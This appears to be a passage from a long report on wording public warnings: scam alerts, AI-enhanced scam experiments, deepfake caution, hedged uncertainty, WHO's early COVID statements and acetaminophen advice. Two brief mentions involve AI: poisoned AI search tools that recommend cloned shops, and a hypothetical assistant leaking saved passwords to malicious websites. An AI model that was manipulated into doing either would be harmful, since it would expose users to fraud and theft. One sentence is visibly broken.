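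*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) measured how long after registration addresses used in all kinds of attack first appeared in VirusTotal, a service that collects reports of malicious sites. Of 1.16 million addresses, 7.4% appeared within a day and 29.9% within a week, but the median was 60 days. A list of names can therefore still catch many scams if the authority acts quickly, though it is nearly useless against the fastest ones.

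Fraudsters can also operate under several names at once. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists four lookalike addresses for a single shoe brand, Russell & Bromley. AI search tools were recommending cloned shops like these, which took payment for goods that never arrived. An alert about one address would not have covered the other three.

Checking which firms are authorised avoids the problem of new names. Fraudsters cannot add a name to the FCA's register, so advising people to check the firm on the FCA's Firm Checker covers any new name they invent. The weakness is cloning, in which a fraudster uses the name of a firm already on the register. The FCA therefore advises people who receive an unexpected call or message to reply using the contact details on the Firm Checker.

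The Warning List remains useful for identifying large businesses that want to keep their name. HTX was still using its name more than two years after the FCA listed it. Software can also check the list for people who would never think to. The free scam checker Ask Silver, which National Trading Standards recommends, draws on FCA data when a user sends it a screenshot of a suspicious advertisement.

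### The Ontario experiment

Warnings can also appear beside the offer itself. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's investment regulator, tested this with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. In the experiment, reported in the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), 2,010 Canadian adults each received $10,000 in simulated money and had to invest all of it. They chose among six posts on an imitation social media feed, three genuine offers and three scams. Their pay depended partly on how well their investments did.

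The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first saw ordinary scams, with spelling mistakes and guaranteed returns. The second saw versions the researchers had improved with cheap or free AI tools, including a generated video of a supposed expert. The third saw the AI versions after reading a post, apparently from a trusted source such as a regulator, that showed an example of a scam and listed common signs. The fourth saw the AI versions with labels from a simulated browser plug-in, which marked posts as medium or high risk and gave a percentage chance of fraud.

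| Group | People | Average amount placed in scams |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scams, no warning | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams, no warning | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams, general warning first | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams, labels on the posts | 489 | $3,682 |

People put 22% more money into the AI-enhanced scams than into the ordinary ones. The general warning reduced the amount by 10%, which undid a little over half of the advantage that AI had given the scams. The labels reduced it by 31%, so people who saw them put less into the AI-enhanced scams than unwarned people put into the ordinary ones. The share of people who invested in at least one scam fell by 4% with the general warning and by 18% with the labels.

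Some of the 22% may reflect the product advertised rather than better writing, because one of the AI-enhanced posts was for an AI trading algorithm. On the other hand, the researchers did not test deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, because they considered it inappropriate. People who have to invest everything in six offers will put more into scams than people who can close the page, so the percentages are more informative than the dollar amounts.

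The plug-in also flagged every scam, which a real one is unlikely to do. When a tool misses some scams, people may trust the unlabelled ones more. The OSC team's review of earlier research calls this the "implied truth effect". People make a similar mistake when they assume that a firm missing from the Warning List must be safe.

The researchers also had the plug-in flag one genuine offer as medium risk. The published averages imply that this offer attracted about $1,060, compared with about $2,630 for each of the two genuine offers without a label. The offers differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the whole gap. People put almost the same total into posts marked high risk ($2,406) as into posts marked medium risk ($2,333). If readers react to a label but ignore its level, a milder warning does little to protect a wrongly suspected firm, and c in the warning threshold would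 be close to one. The OSC team wants further research to confirm this finding, because the amounts people put into labelled posts varied widely.

### How large the effects are and how fast they fade

General warnings also worked for a while in other experiments. In one US study that the OSC team summarises, short educational videos reduced people's willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by 44%. The effect faded over six months, but a second round of education strengthened it. In another, interactive training improved people's ability to tell scams from genuine messages by 5% to 15%, but the improvement had disappeared ten days later. It also applied only to emails, the format used in the training, and not to text messages or letters.

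In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) telephoned people who had already lost money to fraud and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had once worked in telemarketing called to pitch a mock scam, either the one in the warning or a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept outright. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect weakened between weeks two and four, while the effect of a warning about a different scam did not. A specific method alert may therefore be stronger at first and need repeating sooner.

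*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results from a field trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Employees who received training after falling for a fake email did less than two percentage points better than those who received none. Most employees shown the training page closed it almost at once. Workplace training differs from a public warning, but an authority has even less power than an employer to make people read what it publishes.

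Warnings that arrive just before a harmful act seem to work better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and phishing sites and a quarter of Chrome's. But they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, so timing alone does not make a warning effective. People may have learned to dismiss certificate warnings because these often appeared on harmless sites.

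In Western Australia, the state government looked for possible victims in records of money transfers between 2013 and 2017 and wrote to them to explain why it suspected a scam. Of those who received a letter, 73% stopped sending money to the places concerned and another 13% sent less. These figures are impressive for people who had already been deceived, but some would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or realised the truth, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

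All this suggests that a warning at the moment of payment should work better than a general campaign. The Ontario experiment comes closest to a direct test, since the labels appeared during the choice and the general warning came before it. The labels prevented about three times as much loss, but they also identified particular offers, so they had an advantage in content as well as timing. The experiment also had no fraudster on the telephone telling participants to ignore the label, which often happens when a victim is about to make a bank transfer. A bank could separate the effect of content from that of timing by randomly showing customers either a general warning or one about the specific payee on the payment screen.

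### Doubt about genuine videos

A method alert can also make people distrust real content. In two online experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information made participants more likely to believe that any video was fake, including genuine ones, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

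Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, from bias, the readiness to give one answer rather than the other. The warnings changed only bias. More people would have rejected a fake after reading them, but only because more people rejected everything, including genuine footage, which could benefit a politician caught on camera.

Later studies have mostly supported this pessimism. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and the rest selected at least one genuine video. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that common measures against false news also made people less willing to believe true news. Clark and Lewandowsky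 (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake video of a confession. Many of those warned that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

General suspicion is less harmful in a scam alert than in politics. Someone who doubts a genuine call from their daughter can take two minutes to ring her back, but people who doubt a genuine video of a politician usually have no quick way to check it and may stop believing what they see. The harm from excess doubt therefore depends on whether the alert gives people a way to resolve it, which "Beware of deepfakes" does not.

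### Criminals who pose as the authority

People who have learned to trust official warnings are a good target for fake ones. The FCA received 4,465 reports of fraudsters using its name in the first half of 2025, and 480 people had sent the fraudsters money. Some criminals also impersonate INTERPOL, the international police organisation, in messages that show its Secretary General's photograph and claim that the recipient is a wanted person.

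Others offer to recover money the victim has already lost, and INTERPOL warns that they are often the people who stole it. *Bust-AD*, an investigation by the research group Debunk.org, describes Facebook advertisements that used a deepfake of a television reporter to promise scam victims reimbursement through INTERPOL. Past victims have good reason to pay attention to a message that appears to come from the police.

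A video call no longer proves much about who is calling, either. According to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*, police in Eswatini arrested 82 people and seized a replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs. The group had used it to pose as Brazil's Federal Police on video calls. Criminals may no longer need a physical set. In News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams*, investigators in Osaka suspect that AI generated or altered the face of a supposed officer on a recorded call.

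INTERPOL says it never contacts members of the public directly, demands money or asks for bank details, so any message in its name that does is fake. People can apply this rule however good the imitation is, because they don't have to judge a logo, a face or an email address. INTERPOL's examples of fakes include an email that appeared to come from its real domain.

An authority that does write to people cannot copy the whole rule. The FCA has to contact firms before listing them, and a company that receives an unexpected letter has good reason to wonder whether it is a fraud. But an authority can still promise never to ask for a payment or a password, and it can publish every alert on its website so people can find it without following a link. Someone who receives a warning should look up the authority independently, then check that the alert is on its website or call the number listed there.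 The contact details in the message can't be used to verify it, since a fraudster would supply those too.

### Advice that works against a perfect fake

On 19 October 2026, INTERPOL (2026) launched a campaign against deepfake scams with three short AI-generated videos. The campaign describes situations such as a supposed colleague requesting a bank transfer on a video call and a relative ringing in trouble. The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams* (2026) quotes Toshinobu Yasuhira, director of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre: "AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam." His examples are spelling mistakes, inconsistent branding and clumsy formatting.

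National Trading Standards still tells shoppers to look for bad spelling, low-quality images and awkward layouts. Shoppers will spot a careless fraudster this way, but the researchers in Ontario used widely available tools to remove the spelling mistakes from a fake offer. The advice can do harm if people take a well-written site as evidence that it is genuine. Authorities should at least add that a lack of mistakes doesn't show that a site is genuine.

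INTERPOL's slogan, "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait", gives people a procedure to follow instead of relying on them to detect the scam. Waiting works because many scams depend on urgency, while a genuine request can usually wait ten minutes. Validating means checking through a channel the caller does not control, such as a number already saved in the victim's phone. Even a fraudster who has copied a daughter's voice perfectly cannot answer her phone without also taking control of it.

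The campaign also recommends a safe word. *Palabra segura contra deepfakes* (Cámara Ríos, 2026) describes this as a secret phrase or question that relatives or close friends agree on in advance. When a call seems suspicious, the person who receives it asks the caller for the secret. This tests what the caller knows instead of how they look or sound, so better voice cloning does not weaken it. The secret has to stay off social media, and a family should change it after anyone says it to a stranger.

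A safe word can fail if a frightened relative forgets it or a fraudster claims to be a doctor or police officer calling on the relative's behalf. It also protects only people who already know each other, so it doesn't help against a stranger selling an investment. The best fallback is to hang up and call back if the word is forgotten, and to check the register of authorised firms if the caller is offering an investment.

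Ringing back to check a call takes so little effort that an authority can recommend it without hedging, even though the authority doesn't know whether a particular call is fake.

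## Wording the uncertainty

An authority that names a firm or a product usually has some doubt. It can express that doubt with a word such as "may", give a range of figures, or explain what it does not know. Its choice can affect how well readers understand the strength of the evidence, how much they trust the claim and the authority, and whether they intend to act.

A hedged warning can lower readers' trust in a claim without lowering their trust in the regulator or stopping them from protecting themselves. Some loss of trust in the claim is appropriate, since people should trust an accusation against a broker less if the regulator has one complaint than if it has forty. The hedge does harm when readers also decide that the regulator is incompetent, or keep sending money to a broker they could easily have avoided.

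### Ranges and statements of doubt

An authority seems to lose less trust by giving a numerical range than by saying vaguely that a figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

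The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The table gives their pooled results for the online experiments, with each effect measured relative to text that expressed no doubt.

| Outcome | Range of figures | Statement of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the figure as uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
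| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of people who read no hedge trusted the figure more than the average person who read the statement of doubt. Neither wording reduced trust in the source much.

The comparison somewhat favors the numeric range, because the range also showed readers that the estimate was probably within 5% of the truth. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a much wider range. In spring 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Adding a statement that the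 figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. Even a range whose top was twice the estimate therefore lowered trust less than the vague statement did, though all these effects are very small.

Ranges make a text slightly harder to read. In an earlier version of the same study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), participants rated the text without a hedge easiest to understand, followed by the statement of doubt and then the range. But these were people's own ratings, and a vague sentence can feel easy to understand because it contains so little information.

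Readers often notice doubt without registering how much there is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range, or changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower", people did not see the figure as significantly more uncertain. The researchers suggest that participants could not tell whether a given range was wide for unemployment statistics. The risk levels on the labels in the Ontario investment experiment also made little difference. A calibrated hedge may therefore need a comparison. For example, "forty complaints" is more informative if the regulator adds that brokers of this size usually attract two a year.

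Readers can miss a single hedging word. Participants thought "an estimated 116,000" was no more uncertain than "116,000". On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Only the version with the range made readers see the figure as significantly more uncertain (d = 0.19), and neither hedge affected trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. If readers treat accusations the same way, they learn little about the evidence from the "may be" on the FCA's standard page, and the phrase does little to protect the firm.

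### How readers interpret "likely" and "may"

People who notice a probability word can interpret it very differently from one another. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and pooled the percentages that members of the public attached to common terms.

| Word | Average interpretation | Lowest and highest study average |
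|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% |

Individuals differed far more than these averages suggest, interpreting "unlikely" as anything from 0% to 85% and "very likely" as anything from 20% to 100%. Official definitions don't help readers who never see them. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, but the average reader took "rare" to mean about 10%.

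Readers' interpretations of a probability word vary less when numbers appear next to it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

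With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. It rose to 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to a table of definitions raised it to only 39%, and a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word raised it to 40%. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it, so an authority's definition of "likely" may not reach most of its readers if it appears only in a glossary.

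Brackets worked less well in earlier experiments with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where the overlap was 34%, compared with 19% for a linked table. Wintle and colleagues think this is partly because the same probability can fit more than one category on the panel's scale. "Likely" means above 66% and "very likely" above 90%, so an event with a 95% chance is both. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends an adapted version of that scale, but notes that researchers consistently criticise using such words on their own.

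In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or combined with words. But officials sometimes avoid numbers because they think the public dislikes them.

The review gives pooled averages for 14 terms, but not for "may" or "cannot rule out." Both are hard to interpret because they set no upper limit on the probability. "This toy may be toxic" is true whether the probability is 2% or 98%. "We cannot rule out that this toy is toxic" is true even if nobody has tested it, yet a parent could easily think someone has found evidence of toxicity.

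Two phrases can also suggest similar probabilities but lead readers to different conclusions. Teigen (2025), a psychologist, describes asking people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds judged the first forecaster more right. "Possible" directs attention to reasons something might happen, and "not certain" to reasons it might not.

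The wording of uncertainty can affect decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". A control group, however, gave both phrases the same probability. By the same logic, "it is possible that this heater can catch fire" should prompt more caution than "it is not certain that this heater can catch fire".

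"Cannot rule out" contains two negatives, so its direction is less obvious. Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun devised a test of direction in which people complete a sentence. An authority could ask a few dozen people to finish "We cannot rule out that the heater can catch fire, because..." and count how many give reasons for danger and how many for safety.

### Explaining why the evidence is uncertain

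Some hedges give a reason for the doubt. *Public Reactions to Risk Messages Communicating Different Sources of Uncertainty* (Markon and Lemyre, 2013) tested three reasons: a lack of data, contradictory data and disagreement among experts. In the study, 434 Canadians read a fictitious government message about a new micro-organism in tap water. Half the messages warned of a health risk and told people to stop drinking the water. The rest said there was no risk and told people to carry on drinking it. Each message either gave one of the three reasons for doubt or expressed no doubt. Participants then rated the risk to their health from 1 to 8.

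| Doubt expressed | Average rating after a warning | Average rating after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.56 | 4.15 |
| Lack of data | 5.43 | 3.69 |
| Contradictory data | 4.62 | 4.30 |
| Disagreement among experts | 4.67 | 4.49 |

People still distinguished clearly between a warning and a reassurance when the message mentioned a lack of data, but when it mentioned disagreement or contradictory data, they rated the risk about the same after reading either one. Markon and Lemyre suggest that readers take disagreement as a sign that there is another legitimate view, so they discount the official one.

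The effect of hedging the warnings themselves is less certain. Mentioning disagreement or contradictory data lowered the perceived risk by about 0.9 points compared with an unhedged warning, just short of statistical significance. Neither people's intention to drink the water nor their trust in the government differed significantly between the four warnings. The clearest loss of trust was among people who read that the water was safe, whose trust averaged 3.63 if the message mentioned expert disagreement and 4.95 if it mentioned a lack of data. Authorities therefore seem to risk losing more trust by dismissing a disputed danger than by warning about it.

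A larger project found no such advantage for admitting a lack of data. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK during the first months of the pandemic. In one, participants read that an estimated 8 in every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed. They trusted the figure less (d = 0.24) and were less inclined to use it in decisions (d = 0.20). Attributing the uncertainty to a lack of data instead had almost the same effects (d = 0.28 and 0.19).

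The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Markon and Lemyre had only about 53 people in each group, too few to detect effects of that size reliably. Their message also recommended an action, whereas Schneider and colleagues gave people a statistic and no advice. People who hear that nobody has enough data on a microbe may sensibly stop drinking the water, whereas hearing that a death rate is uncertain gives them less reason to rely on it. Schneider and colleagues' study is the stronger evidence about trust, but Markon and Lemyre's tap-water experiment is closer to an official warning.

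Schneider and colleagues also found that people were no more willing to use the figure when told the evidence was high quality than when told nothing about its quality. Readers seem to assume that official evidence is good unless told otherwise. Officials can therefore lose influence by admitting that their evidence is weak and gain little by describing it as strong, so they have a reason not to mention its quality.

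*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) tested German students' reactions to texts adapted from those of public health and radiation protection authorities. The students had less confidence in the assessors' competence when the text expressed doubt about whether mobile phone radiation caused headaches. Replacing an estimate of 2,400 leukaemia cases linked to power lines with a range of 100 to 2,400 had no such effect. This could mean that readers mind doubt about the size of a danger less than doubt about its existence. It could also be another case of numbers doing better than words, since the doubt about leukaemia cases was in figures and the doubt about headaches was in a sentence.

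### Why studies of trust disagree

Average results can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises earlier studies in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

People's prior beliefs may be part of the explanation. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Another 1,001 people gave their views on extreme weather, then read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they had not. In each experiment, half the participants also read that the evidence was uncertain and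 why.

The statement of doubt lowered people's trust in both the information and its source when the evidence fitted their beliefs, and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to doubt making welcome evidence less supportive and unwelcome evidence less threatening. Hedging would therefore appear to damage trust in an experiment where most participants agree with the message, and to increase it where most disagree. In a mixed group, the effects could cancel out.

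This probably does not explain every conflict. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to doubt about migration figures, perhaps because the figures were not controversial enough. Dries and colleagues found no sign that the effect of doubt depended on earlier beliefs among people who read that vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, the message most like a safety warning. They suspect too few people in that group held strong views, and the larger hurricane experiment did show the pattern for both messages.

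Suppose an authority warns that a popular AI assistant is unsafe. If the pattern holds, admitting doubt would make satisfied users trust the authority more and people who already disliked the assistant trust the authority less. But people can trust a warning without being persuaded by it. Participants who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were less likely to believe it when the text expressed doubt, whatever they had thought before. Satisfied users might likewise consider the authority fair and keep using the assistant.

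### One sentence rewritten three ways

Imagine that an AI oversight body has tested this assistant and drafts the following sentence: "In some cases, the assistant may disclose saved passwords." Readers cannot tell how often this happens, who receives the passwords or whether anyone has seen it happen. The body could instead write one of these:

- With a number: "In our tests, the assistant gave a saved password to a malicious website in 20 of 200 attempts, or 10% (range 7% to 15%)."
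- With a stated gap in knowledge: "In our tests, the assistant gave saved passwords to malicious websites. We do not yet know whether criminals are exploiting this flaw."
- With a named source of doubt: "In our tests, the assistant gave saved passwords to malicious websites. The developer's tests found no leaks, and we are checking whether it tested a newer version."

The sentence with a number has the best support. Van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues found that a range reduced trust less than a vague statement did, and Wintle's team found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included figures. But the range here covers only chance variation in 200 attempts. The issuing body should make clear that a user's own risk also depends on how often they come across such a website. It should not invent a percentage when it has no counts. *Dimensions of uncertainty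 communication* cites research showing that people who estimate probabilities by judgement tend to be overconfident, and a precise figure would hide that tendency.

The tap-water experiment supports the sentence that states a gap in the data, since mentioning a lack of data barely changed how dangerous people thought the water was. Schneider's results suggest that admitting the gap could still reduce trust somewhat. The wording limits that loss by stating the test findings without hedging and expressing doubt only about what the issuing body does not know.

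The sentence about the developer's tests has the weakest evidence behind it, because disagreement was one of the reasons that blurred the difference between warning and reassurance in the tap-water experiment. Markon and Lemyre suggest that explaining a disagreement might work better than merely mentioning it, but they did not test this. In Schneider's third experiment, explaining why the evidence was low quality made no significant difference compared with only calling it low quality. The authority should still disclose a serious dispute. Otherwise the developer will disclose it, as Peloton did when it called the treadmill warning inaccurate, and readers will wonder why the authority kept quiet.

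Given these test results, the body could reasonably publish the count and the gap together, and mention the developer's tests only if they cast real doubt on the body's own results.

### How much protection a hedge costs

The case for hedging depends on b and c, the shares of a warning's benefit and of its false-alarm harm that remain after hedging. Schneider's results allow a rough guess at b. Suppose people act once their intention passes a certain point, and half would act on an unhedged warning. If the hedge lowers everyone's intention by 0.2 standard deviations, 42% will act instead of 50%, so b is 0.84. If only 10% would have acted on the unhedged warning, the share falls to 6.9% and b is 0.69. Hedging would therefore remove a larger share of the benefit when a warning already reaches or persuades few people.

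These figures are only illustrative, because intending to use a death rate in decisions is very different from returning a product or ending a call. None of these experiments measured c, so they cannot show whether hedging is worthwhile overall.

The participants were also in little danger. Those in the tap-water experiment knew that the micro-organism was fictitious. The COVID-19 experiments concerned a real emergency, but participants read a statistic and, unlike the target of a scam call, did not have to decide anything within minutes. None of these researchers tested a warning about an AI system. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with deepfake warnings suggests that clear wording may not be enough in such warnings.

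The largest gap in the evidence is on legal hedges. A phrase such as "may in some cases be inconsistent with applicable requirements" expresses three doubts at once: whether something happened, how often, and whether it was wrong. The experiments described here mostly tested one clear statement of doubt at a time. Legal hedges could do more harm than those statements because they are harder to follow, or less because readers skip them.

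Authorities could test the wording of warnings during ordinary recalls. When a company has customers' contact details, the regulator could have the company send half of them the lawyers' wording and the other half a version that gives a number or states what is not known, then count how many in each group claim a refund. Both groups would receive the same instructions on the same day, and the regulator could send the more effective version to everyone who had not responded within a week.

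## Telling people what to do: health advisories

Health officials can give firm advice about a danger they do not yet understand, much as the FCA tells people to avoid a firm that only "may be" breaking the law. A doctor who does not know whether a new virus spreads between people can tell nurses to wear masks around patients who have it. Officials make a mistake when they weaken advice that is easy to follow because they are unsure of the facts, or when they give firm advice without considering the burden of following it.

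### The parts of an emergency message

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, recommends separating doubt from advice. WHO's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017) tells authorities to state explicitly what they know and do not know at a given time, and to promote specific actions that people can realistically take. CDC's *CERC* (2018), the introduction to the agency's manual on emergency communication, adds what officials are doing to fill the gaps and how they will provide updates. Together these make a message with five parts:

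1. What we know.
2. What we do not know.
3. What we are doing to find out.
4. What you should do now.
5. When we will next update you.

The hedges belong in the second part. The fourth part doesn't need them if the action is worth taking despite the doubt. The CDC does not require a time for the next update, but giving one helps people tell whether the advice is still current.

WHO rates the evidence for both of its recommendations as moderate. Its experts made strong recommendations even where the studies were weak, partly because reports from past emergencies suggested clear benefits. The format is therefore sensible, but nobody has shown that it prevents more illness than presenting the same facts another way.

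### What WHO said about spread between people in January 2020

WHO's first statements about COVID-19 show what can happen when a hedged finding reaches the public without advice. Most of these dates come from the timeline WHO (2020) published to explain its response.

- 5 January: WHO publishes its first report on a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. In a separate notice, it advises governments to take precautions against respiratory infections.
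- 10 January: WHO sends countries technical guidance. It writes that the evidence suggests "no or limited human-to-human transmission", according to Medical Xpress (2020).
- 12 January: In WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a public notice, the agency reports no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence" of spread between people. It adds that it is "reassured" by the quality of China's investigations.
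- 14 January: At a press briefing, WHO says limited spread between people is "certainly possible". On Twitter, it writes that preliminary Chinese investigations have found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission".
- 19 January: WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific tweets that there is evidence of limited spread.
- 21 January: The same office says "at least some" spread is now very clear, and cites infections among health workers.
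- 22 January: A WHO team that has visited Wuhan reports evidence of spread there, but says it needs more investigation to know the extent.
- 23 January: WHO's emergency committee splits evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency.
- 30 January: WHO declares the emergency. Countries outside China have reported 98 cases, including eight that people caught outside China.

The tweet of 14 January gave no advice. It reported what Chinese investigators had not found, and readers had to work out for themselves what to do. Even so, according to Business Insider, it is widely quoted as an example of advice that was plainly wrong in hindsight.

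"No clear evidence" is more reassuring the more likely investigators were to find evidence if the virus was spreading. Suppose the chance of spread was 50% before they looked. If they had a 90% chance of finding clear evidence of any spread, finding none lowers the chance of spread to 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, the chance of spread is still 44%. WHO's own risk assessment that day called for more work to find out whether investigators were missing people with mild symptoms or none, so the search was probably closer to the second case, which readers could not have known from the tweet.

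The word "clear" also made it easy to miss that there was already some evidence and that WHO was waiting for better. According to an earlier WHO timeline, Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead, told the briefing that there may have been limited spread among the 41 confirmed cases, mainly within families. Business Insider cites a report that unease inside WHO about her warning prompted the tweet. If that is right, her accurate, hedged warning led officials to publish a more comforting hedged statement the same day.

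WHO's defence is that Van Kerkhove warned of a possible wider outbreak at that briefing and said spread between people would not be surprising, given experience with related viruses. WHO had also advised precautions from the start. In its guidance of 10 January, it told health workers to use masks, gloves and other protection against a virus that spreads through droplets and contact. This advice was right even though the facts were unsettled, but it went to governments and hospitals, while the public saw the tweet.

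Health Policy Watch argues that WHO played down the danger for three weeks and then understated this in its official timeline. The timeline does quote the tweet, but it leaves out the phrase "no clear evidence" from the notice of 12 January. WHO also depended on what China told it. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, requested by WHO's member states, was less critical of China's openness than of the slow system around it. The panel concluded that WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people, given what doctors know about respiratory infections. It also thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

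A second review, by a committee examining the International Health Regulations, proposed a new kind of alert for events that need urgent action but may not qualify as emergencies. The emergency committee's split on 23 January shows the need for one. Several members thought they had too little information to declare an emergency, and the rules gave them no intermediate warning to issue instead.

Better wording might not have changed much. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month because many countries did little even after the emergency declaration. Still, WHO had enough information on 14 January to publish something like this:

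- We know of 41 confirmed cases in Wuhan and one in Thailand.
- We do not know whether the virus spreads between people. Related viruses do, and some of these patients are relatives.
- Chinese investigators are tracing patients' contacts and looking for milder cases.
- Until we know more, act as if it spreads. Health workers should wear protective equipment around suspected patients, and anyone who becomes ill after visiting Wuhan should stay away from others and phone a doctor.
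- We will update this notice tomorrow.

Nothing in this version goes beyond what WHO knew. Readers who follow the instruction to act as if the virus spreads would also avoid most of the harm they could do by misjudging the second line.

### Acetaminophen: caution in writing, "don't take it" aloud

On the same day in September 2025, the US government issued cautious written advice and blunt spoken advice about whether taking acetaminophen during pregnancy could cause autism in the child. Acetaminophen is a painkiller and fever reducer sold as Tylenol and called paracetamol in many countries.

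In its press release, the FDA wrote that acetaminophen use in pregnancy "may be associated" with autism and ADHD, but that nobody had established a causal relationship and some studies contradicted the link. It also said that high fevers can endanger the child, that aspirin and ibuprofen have known harms in pregnancy, and that taking acetaminophen "remains reasonable" in some situations. In a letter to doctors, reproduced in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (Makary, 2025), the FDA commissioner asked them only to consider minimising acetaminophen use for routine low-grade fevers.

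President Trump was much less cautious at the White House briefing. "Don't take it," he said of Tylenol, and "There's no downside in not taking it," according to Rev's transcript, *Autism Link Press Conference*. He conceded that a woman with a very high fever who could not "tough it out" would have to take some. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest necessary time. Viewers of the whole event heard at least two different instructions, but Trump told pregnant women around a dozen times not to take Tylenol, according to WHYY's *Trump promotes unproven ties between Tylenol, vaccines and autism* (2025).

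The claim that there was no downside was false. PolitiFact cites medical societies that link untreated fever and pain in pregnancy to miscarriage and preterm birth. Researchers who had raised the concern did not recommend avoiding the drug either. Ann Bauer, who co-wrote a review of 46 studies, and her team had advised judicious use until the science was settled. She told KFF Health News that she had been "sick to [her] stomach" with worry that Kennedy would distort the review's conclusions.

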